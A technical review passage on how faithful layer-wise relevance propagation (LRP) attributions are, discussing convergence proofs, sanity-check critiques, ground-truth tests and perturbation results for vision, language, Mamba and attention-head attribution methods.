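*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that several LRP rules fail this test and proved why for the z-plus rule. Under this rule, each neuron sends non-negative shares of its relevance to the layer below. The backward step through each layer therefore multiplies relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole backward pass is a product of such matrices.

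Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each neuron sends three quarters of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and one quarter to the other neuron in that layer. The table shows two explanations, each starting with all its relevance on a different neuron.

| Layers passed | Relevance starts on neuron 1 | Relevance starts on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
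| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
| 10 | (0.5005, 0.4995) | (0.4995, 0.5005) |

Averaging with non-negative shares can only bring the two explanations closer together. The difference between them halves at every layer, so after ten layers they are nearly identical, although they started from opposite neurons.

Sixt and colleagues consider an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. They prove that the product of the matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The later layers can then change only the overall size or sign of the relevance map, and normalising the map for display removes differences in size.

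Real networks have a finite number of layers, so they only approach this limit, though in simulations they converged exponentially fast. Convolutions slow the convergence because each one mixes only neighbouring positions, so relevance can remain in roughly the right part of the image.

Negative shares prevent this convergence. The test neuron from earlier sections, with contributions of 3 and −1, sends shares of 1.5 and −0.5 under the plain rule. If every neuron in the example split relevance this way, the difference between the explanations would double at each layer. After ten layers, a starting relevance of (1, 0) would become (512.5, −511.5). The map preserves information about the later layers, but it becomes very noisy.

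The theorem also covers the deep Taylor rules for pixels, which never produce negative relevance. It doesn't cover the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, but Sixt and colleagues found that this rule still converged on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured convergence by starting the backward pass from random relevance vectors at a chosen layer and checking how similar the results became. The theorem doesn't cover the plain rule on ReLU networks, where the rule equals gradient times input.

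Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test is a poor way to rank methods. In their experiments, several LRP variants did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test but much better on a test that blurs the regions each method marks as most relevant.

First, the usual measure of similarity between maps gives noisy maps better scores. Two maps of independent random noise have almost no similarity, so an attribution method that ignored the model and returned new noise each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage.

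Second, randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make it relevant. Skip connections also carry information around a randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, the logits after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated with the original logits, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

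Large activations also tend to stay influential. By Binder and colleagues' Theorem 2, if one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger positive contribution is at most about 3%.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map. That is sensible, but their objections don't refute the rank-one result. Sixt and colleagues also ran a test on the trained model in which they changed only the class being explained. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical for the same image. Random weights or unchanged logits can't explain this similarity.

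The result also reveals a gap in perturbation tests, which usually explain only the predicted class, often on images with one main object. On such images, a map that highlights whatever activates the network most strongly can do well even if it would look the same for any other class. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps as showing which input information the model uses, not how much each input contributed to the decision. On that reading, they may still be useful, but they don't measure contributions, as LRP was designed to do. Explaining a second class on the same image is an easy way to detect maps that don't depend on the class.

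### Tests with known ground truth

Synthetic data can provide something closer to a ground truth for testing explanations. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) generates images of artificial birds with removable parts. The tester can, for example, produce the same image without the beak and compare the change in the model's output with the relevance assigned to the beak. This avoids replacing the removed part with an arbitrary filler and tests parts that people can recognise.

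Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, use known equations instead. They trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic system of three variables, 0.25 time units ahead. The equation for its first variable is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x)$$

In a simplified example, a single step of 0.01 time units gives a forecast of approximately $0.9x + 0.1y$. At $x = 5$ and $y = 10$, the forecast is 5.5. The natural attribution is 4.5 for $x$, 1 for $y$ and 0 for the third variable, $z$. Over longer periods the variables interact, but the reference scores still come from the equations, not the network.

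Higgs and colleagues built separate references for three families of methods. Gradients measure sensitivity, LRP and gradient times input have an implicit baseline, and integrated gradients and SHAP use a baseline that the user chooses. Comparing the families showed that they measure different things, so scoring them all against one reference would penalise some methods even when their results are correct.

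The network explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data, yet its attributions could differ most from the physical references where its forecasts were best. The attributions may still have been faithful, because a network can make accurate forecasts with a function whose slopes differ from those of the real system, and a faithful attribution would reproduce that difference. The equations that define the weather-like system are therefore only an approximate ground truth for the network.

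## Faithfulness results on vision, language and state-space models

Most published evidence about LRP's faithfulness comes from perturbation tests, and every study has its own scale. Some researchers record a probability and others a logit, which has no upper limit. They also replace the removed inputs with different values and remove different amounts at each step. A score of 1.77 on one model and 4.72 on another therefore doesn't show which model LRP explains better. Scores are only meaningfully comparable between methods in the same study, on the same model and with the same test.

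### VGG16 and a vision transformer

Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias tested DynamicLRP on VGG16 with 3,800 photographs from ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. At each step they replaced 1,024 pixels with the corresponding pixels from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph.

| Method | ABPC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.00 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
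| Gradient (saliency) | 0.73 | 2.58 | 1.85 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.50 | 2.87 | 1.37 |
| Zennit | 1.69 | 2.72 | 1.02 |
| DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 2.65 | 0.88 |

They also report an ABPC of 1.62 for GradSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and 1.39 for integrated gradients.

DynamicLRP has the best ABPC but only the third-best comprehensiveness. Compared with random order, it gains 0.25 when the most relevant pixels are removed first and 1.52 when the least relevant are removed first. SmoothGrad gains 0.47 and 1.03. DynamicLRP's lead therefore comes from sufficiency, since it was best at identifying pixels the model could do without. On photographs with one main object, separating the object from the background may be enough to identify those pixels. SmoothGrad's advantage in comprehensiveness is also hard to interpret, because removing scattered pixels can lower the output for reasons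 unrelated to the evidence the model normally uses.

The gap of 0.08 between DynamicLRP and Zennit is weak evidence for operation-level rules. VGG16 consists of convolutions, fully connected layers, ReLUs and pooling, all of which Zennit supports. With the same rules and settings, the two tools should produce the same map, so the difference probably comes from the settings. The paper does not report an uncertainty for the gap.

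Lee and colleagues tested the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, blurring four patches of 16 by 16 pixels per step. DynamicLRP tied with AttnLRP at 1.46 using the hand-set values of $\gamma$ described earlier. The two methods had the same comprehensiveness (1.78) and almost the same sufficiency (0.32 and 0.33). Integrated gradients scored 0.10, GradSHAP scored 0.07, and gradient times input did about as well as a random order, so LRP's rules make a large difference on this model.

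### Sentiment and next-token prediction on Llama

AttnLRP was the leading attribution method for language models. In 2024, Achtibat and colleagues had reported that it outperformed CP-LRP in tests that insert or delete tokens. Lee and colleagues adapted their evaluation from that work and ran it on Llama-3.2-1B, masking one token per step. The two tasks were classifying film reviews from the IMDB dataset and predicting the next token of a Wikipedia article from the previous 512.

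| Method | ABPC on IMDB | ABPC on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.77 | 1.68 |
| GradSHAP | 2.61 | 1.59 |
| DynamicLRP | 3.18 | 2.59 |
| AttnLRP | 3.73 | 3.16 |

DynamicLRP scored 15% below AttnLRP on the reviews and 18% below it on Wikipedia, although the paper's abstract describes the software as matching or surpassing specialised implementations. DynamicLRP still scored higher than both gradient-based methods on both tasks.

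Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two methods distribute relevance, not to the quality of the signal. They argue that DynamicLRP spreads relevance over many equally influential tokens, while AttnLRP produces sharper peaks, which rank-based measures favour. This explanation doesn't work as stated, because perturbation curves depend only on the order of the scores and not on the sharpness of the peaks. DynamicLRP must have ranked some tokens in a worse order to lose on this test.

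Several known differences between the tools could have that effect. Every Llama block has two residual additions, where DynamicLRP splits relevance by absolute value and AttnLRP's software splits it in proportion to the signed terms. DynamicLRP may also fail to recognise Llama's normalisation layers if they appear in the graph as separate operations. Lee and colleagues didn't test these possibilities one at a time, so the cause is unknown. A simple first test would be to change only the addition rule.

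### Answer spans on SQuAD

DynamicLRP's best language results come from extractive question answering. Lee and colleagues tested it on the answerable questions in the validation set of SQuAD v2, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often the most relevant token outside the question fell inside the correct answer and inside the model's chosen answer.

| Method | BERT: correct / chosen | RoBERTa-large: correct / chosen | Flan-T5-large: correct / chosen |
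|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8% / 55.8% | 35.3% / 13.4% | 79.8% / 12.7% |
| GradSHAP | 41.9% / 52.7% | 37.4% / 14.3% | 79.5% / 15.7% |
| AttnLRP | 51.7% / 80.5% | not supported | not supported |
| DynamicLRP | 57.9% / 98.6% | 93.7% / 88.9% | 95.1% / 98.6% |

BERT is the only model on which the two LRP tools can be compared directly, and DynamicLRP performs clearly better there. On the other two models, DynamicLRP's main advantage is that it runs, because AttnLRP's software had no implementation for either architecture.

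The main results table gives 88.9% for RoBERTa's chosen answers, but the appendix gives 97.47%. The main table probably contains the wrong entry, because 88.9% matches the appendix's 88.95% for a stricter test, which compares the two most relevant tokens with the exact start and end of the answer. The higher figure is also more plausible, since relevance should point to the model's own answer at least as often as to the correct one.

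The figures for gradient methods have a more serious problem. Flan-T5's chosen answer matched the correct one exactly in 83.65% of cases and differed in about 16%. If the top token under integrated gradients was inside the correct answer in 79.8% of cases, it must have been inside the chosen answer in at least 63%, but the table gives 12.7%. Small differences in how an exact match treats wording can't explain this gap, so the two figures must come from different examples or different definitions. The figures behind the paper's claim that gradient methods fail to locate the chosen answer therefore need to be recalculated. DynamicLRP's figures pass the same check.

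This test would be easy to pass even with correct figures, because it requires only that relevance reach the selected words. On Llama, where the test was harder and AttnLRP was available, DynamicLRP came second.

### Gains from positional relevance

Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP with PA-LRP, their extension that also collects relevance for positions. Their image tests used three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT on ImageNet. They masked between 10% and 90% of each image and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

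Subtracting the most-relevant-first area from the least-relevant-first area gives a measure like ABPC. For the predicted class, PA-LRP raised this measure from 41.4 to 45.1 on the base model, from 40.2 to 44.3 on the small one and from 41.0 to 46.5 on the tiny one. PA-LRP also scored highest on all three models when explaining the true class. Most of the gain came from removing the least relevant regions first. When the most relevant regions were removed first, AttnLRP did better in three of six comparisons, by up to 1.2 points.

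The language experiments used versions of Llama fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. The generation test adds tokens to an empty text in order of relevance, and the pruning test removes them from the full text. In both tests, higher activation scores and lower error scores are better. The results for Llama 2 7B include two partial versions of the method.

| Method | Generation: activation | Generation: error | Pruning: activation | Pruning: error |
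|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.63 | 0.777 | 6.55 |
| Positions only | 0.771 | 6.79 | 0.771 | 6.82 |
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.52 | 0.790 | 6.33 |
| PA-LRP without separate totals per layer | 0.759 | 7.12 | 0.758 | 7.16 |

PA-LRP normally keeps a separate positional total for each layer and adds up only the positive entries. In the last row, which omits this step, it did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures, although it still included positional relevance. The improvement therefore depends heavily on how the method adds up the scores. Bakish and colleagues don't report AttnLRP with the same positive-only summation, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from positional relevance.

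The claimed 51.41% reduction in generation error on TinyLlama, a smaller model, comes from the positions-only version, which lowered the error from 8.07 to 3.92. The full method lowered it to 4.92, a reduction of 39%, and had a slightly worse pruning error than AttnLRP (4.08 compared with 4.03).

Llama 3 8B, tested without fine-tuning, showed smaller gains. On multiple-choice questions, the activation score in the generation test rose from 0.365 to 0.377 and the error fell from 66.4 to 61.3. For next-token prediction, the activation score rose only from 0.559 to 0.562. Positional relevance seems to help fairly consistently, but how much it helps varies a lot with the task.

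### CP-LRP or AttnLRP?

The dispute over whether to send relevance through the softmax has produced several direct comparisons. You et al. applied both methods to BERT on two sentiment datasets, SST (single sentences) and IMDB (long reviews). They correlated each method's attributions with leave-one-out scores, obtained by masking one token at a time and recording the change in the logit. They also measured perturbation curves. The table includes attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers.

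| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: LeRF minus MoRF | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: LeRF minus MoRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does, but the two methods are nearly equal on IMDB. On the perturbation curves, AttnLRP does slightly better on SST and CP-LRP does slightly better on IMDB.

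The first row shows why these measures can conflict. The correlation is measured against leave-one-out, yet on IMDB the leave-one-out ranking scores less than half as much on the perturbation curves as either LRP method. An attribution that closely matched leave-one-out would therefore do badly on this perturbation test. Long reviews usually repeat their opinion in several places, and leave-one-out gives low scores to redundant words. You and colleagues also removed tokens in blocks of 16 to draw the IMDB curves, but computed the leave-one-out scores from single tokens.

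They then switched off propagation through the softmax in only some of BERT's 12 layers. The next table gives the correlation with leave-one-out.

| Layers that bypass the softmax | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since bypassing the last six layers worked slightly better than bypassing all 12. The IMDB results don't, because bypassing the early layers produced most of the small gain and bypassing only the last two made agreement worse.

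The ablation also shows roughly how noisy the perturbation scores are. On SST, bypassing layers 2 to 12 gave a score of 0.98, and also bypassing layer 1 lowered it to 0.79. But bypassing only layer 1 raised AttnLRP's score from 0.83 to 0.87. If one layer can change the score by 0.19, the gap of 0.04 between CP-LRP and AttnLRP isn't meaningful.

Two years after AttnLRP appeared, researchers were still choosing between the two rules separately for each model. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) studied three transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. Two, based on the language models Pythia and Gemma 2, read a cell as a list of gene names sorted by activity. The third, scGPT, reads the names together with their activity values. A linear classifier on top of each model predicted the cell type, and the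 researchers explained its logit. Their faithfulness score is again the LeRF area minus the MoRF area.

| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT (blood cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with CP-LRP's attention rule | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
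| Attention rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random order | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

Based on these scores, they used CP-LRP's attention rule for Gemma 2 and AttnLRP's for the other two models. Gemma 2 also needed an equal split of relevance in its gated layers, and the two language models, unlike scGPT, used a special rule for their activation functions.

Software that applies one preset to every model would lose some of the benefit of this selection. AttnLRP's rules would lower the score on Gemma 2 by 13%, and CP-LRP's rule would lower the scores on Pythia by 7% and scGPT by 4%. Both presets would still beat every method outside LRP on all three models, although CP-LRP's lead over integrated gradients on Pythia is tiny. The paper reports no uncertainty for these differences and uses the same scores to choose the rules and to evaluate that choice, so the true drops may be smaller.

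AttnLRP does better in three of the five perturbation comparisons in these two studies, and CP-LRP does better in the other two. All the models are transformers, so the type of architecture alone doesn't determine which rule does better.

For a second task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues connected scGPT to a small transformer that predicts how cells respond when an experimenter alters one gene. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rules with CP-LRP's in the added transformer barely changed the order of the relevance scores, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 for two ways of collecting them. That transformer has only two layers, which limits how far the scores from the two sets of rules can diverge.

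They also removed the input that identifies the altered gene. The correlation between predicted and real responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035, so the model depended on that input. LRP's relevance scores for the input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the size of the resulting changes in output. This check is more convincing than a perturbation curve over many genes, because it tests one specific claim about what the model uses.

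The task used simulated cells, so the researchers knew which genes regulated which others. Relevance for the altered-gene input matched the true network about as well as the model's own predictions did, but much less well than the simulated data did. The shortfall may come from what the model had learned rather than from LRP.

### Mamba and its recurrence

The main faithfulness results for state-space models date from 2024. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP on the image classifier Vim-S and, using four text-classification datasets, on language models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The score is again the LeRF area minus the MoRF area, measured on the logit of the predicted class.

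| Method | Vim-S, ImageNet | Mamba-1.4B, film reviews | Mamba-2.8B, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −0.018 | −0.106 | −0.043 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.209 | −0.383 | −0.675 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Attention rollout | 2.427 | 0.431 | 0.452 |
| MambaAttr | 2.676 | 0.626 | 0.341 |
| Naive LRP | 2.548 | 0.961 | 0.820 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 | 1.248 | 1.157 |

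MambaAttr treats Mamba's recurrence as a form of attention and combines the resulting attention weights with gradients. Naive LRP applies the plain rule to linear and convolution layers and the usual rule to normalisation layers, with no special rules for Mamba.

MambaLRP had the highest score on every model and dataset. Its lead was largest on Vim-S, where it scored 76% higher than MambaAttr. On text, its lead over the next-best method ranged from 4% to 47%. The Vim-S result is partly due to MambaLRP's use of a version of the gamma rule in that model's convolutions, which is unrelated to state-space models.

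Model size affected the rival methods in unexpected ways. On a dataset of medical biographies, SmoothGrad scored 1.661 for Mamba-130M, but −2.300 and −1.908 for the two larger models. A negative score means its ranking was worse than random. Results on a small Mamba model may therefore not carry over to a larger one, even on the same data.

An ablation removed MambaLRP's three special rules one at a time.

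| Version | Mamba-130M, film reviews | Vim-S, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the recurrence rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The recurrence rule, which holds the selection parameters constant, is by far the most important. Dropping it removes 97% of the score on Vim-S and 71% on film reviews. The SiLU rule accounts for only about 2%, even though its leftover term can reverse the sign of a neuron's relevance.

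Naive LRP, which has none of the three rules, unexpectedly scored higher on Vim-S (2.548) than the version that lacks only the recurrence rule (0.144). Either the other two rules lower the score when used without the recurrence rule, or the naive version handles the recurrence differently from the ablated one. The ablation shows that the complete set works, but it doesn't measure each rule's separate contribution.

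DynamicLRP, which applies rules to individual operations, has a rule for every node in Mamba-130M's graph, but Lee and colleagues report no faithfulness score for that model. Covering every node doesn't guarantee faithful attributions. MambaLRP's score depends mostly on how it treats the multiplications inside the recurrence, and a generic product rule that sends relevance into the selection parameters would also cover every node. Running DynamicLRP on Mamba-130M with the same film reviews and perturbation test would show whether its attributions are useful.

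### Attention heads and neurons

LRP also assigns relevance to a model's internal components, and researchers can test these scores more directly with activation patching. They run the model on two inputs, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and record how the output changes. This measures the component's effect without a blurred or blank filler, but each component needs its own run.

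Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation $a$ by the gradient of the output:

$$\Delta f \approx (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{original}}) \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

*RelP* (relevance patching) replaces the derivative with LRP's propagation coefficient, the relevance per unit of activation. The two are equal in a plain ReLU network, so any improvement has to come from parts such as normalisation layers and gates.

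The earlier RMSNorm example shows the difference. The features were 7 and 1, their root mean square was 5, and the first output was 1.4. If the first feature is 0 in the second run, patching it in lowers the output by 1.4. The derivative is 0.004, so attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.028. LRP holds the root mean square constant, which makes the coefficient 0.2 and the predicted fall 1.4. If the first feature is instead 1 in the second run, the true fall is 0.4, while attribution patching predicts 0.024 and LRP predicts 1.2. LRP's estimate is then three times too large, but it is still proportionally much closer than attribution patching's.

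*RelP* reports closer agreement with activation patching than attribution patching does, using a similar amount of computation. This supports the use of LRP's coefficients to estimate causal effects inside a model, which is a stricter requirement than ranking input tokens sensibly.

The results in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) are indirect evidence about AttnLRP's rules, although the paper doesn't compare its method, LTP, with AttnLRP. LTP starts from the direction in the model's final layer that raises one token's logit and carries it backward through the network. It borrows AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax. By default, it also sends half of each attention head's share through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys, the same proportions that AttnLRP's equal splits produce.

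On Llama-3.1-8B, they scored all 1,024 attention heads for 200 sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. LTP's scores correlated at 0.80 with the effects from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that did have an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905 and the signs always agreed.

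Jantsch and colleagues also kept only the highest-ranked heads and neurons and measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained. On a set of factual statements, LTP averaged 123.5% of the original probability, compared with 81.4% for attribution patching. A score above 100% means that the selected components gave the correct answer a higher probability than the full model did, because the selection left out components that lowered it. A faithful account of the model would include those components too. On the sentence task, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored better overall than LTP, at 92.9 compared with 86.9.

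LTP's summed attributions were also far from the explained logit, with an average normalised error of 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. LTP still identified most of the important heads, so a large conservation error does not necessarily make the ranking inaccurate.

Finally, they varied the weight given to the paths that carry content (the values and the ungated branch of each feed-forward layer) relative to the paths that control it (queries, keys and gates). Putting 50% to 70% of the weight on content worked best for scoring input tokens, while about 20% worked best for scoring heads and neurons. CP-LRP gives no relevance to queries and keys, so it is a poor choice for finding the components that direct attention. The best rule can therefore depend on whether the user wants to explain tokens or components, even for the same model and task.
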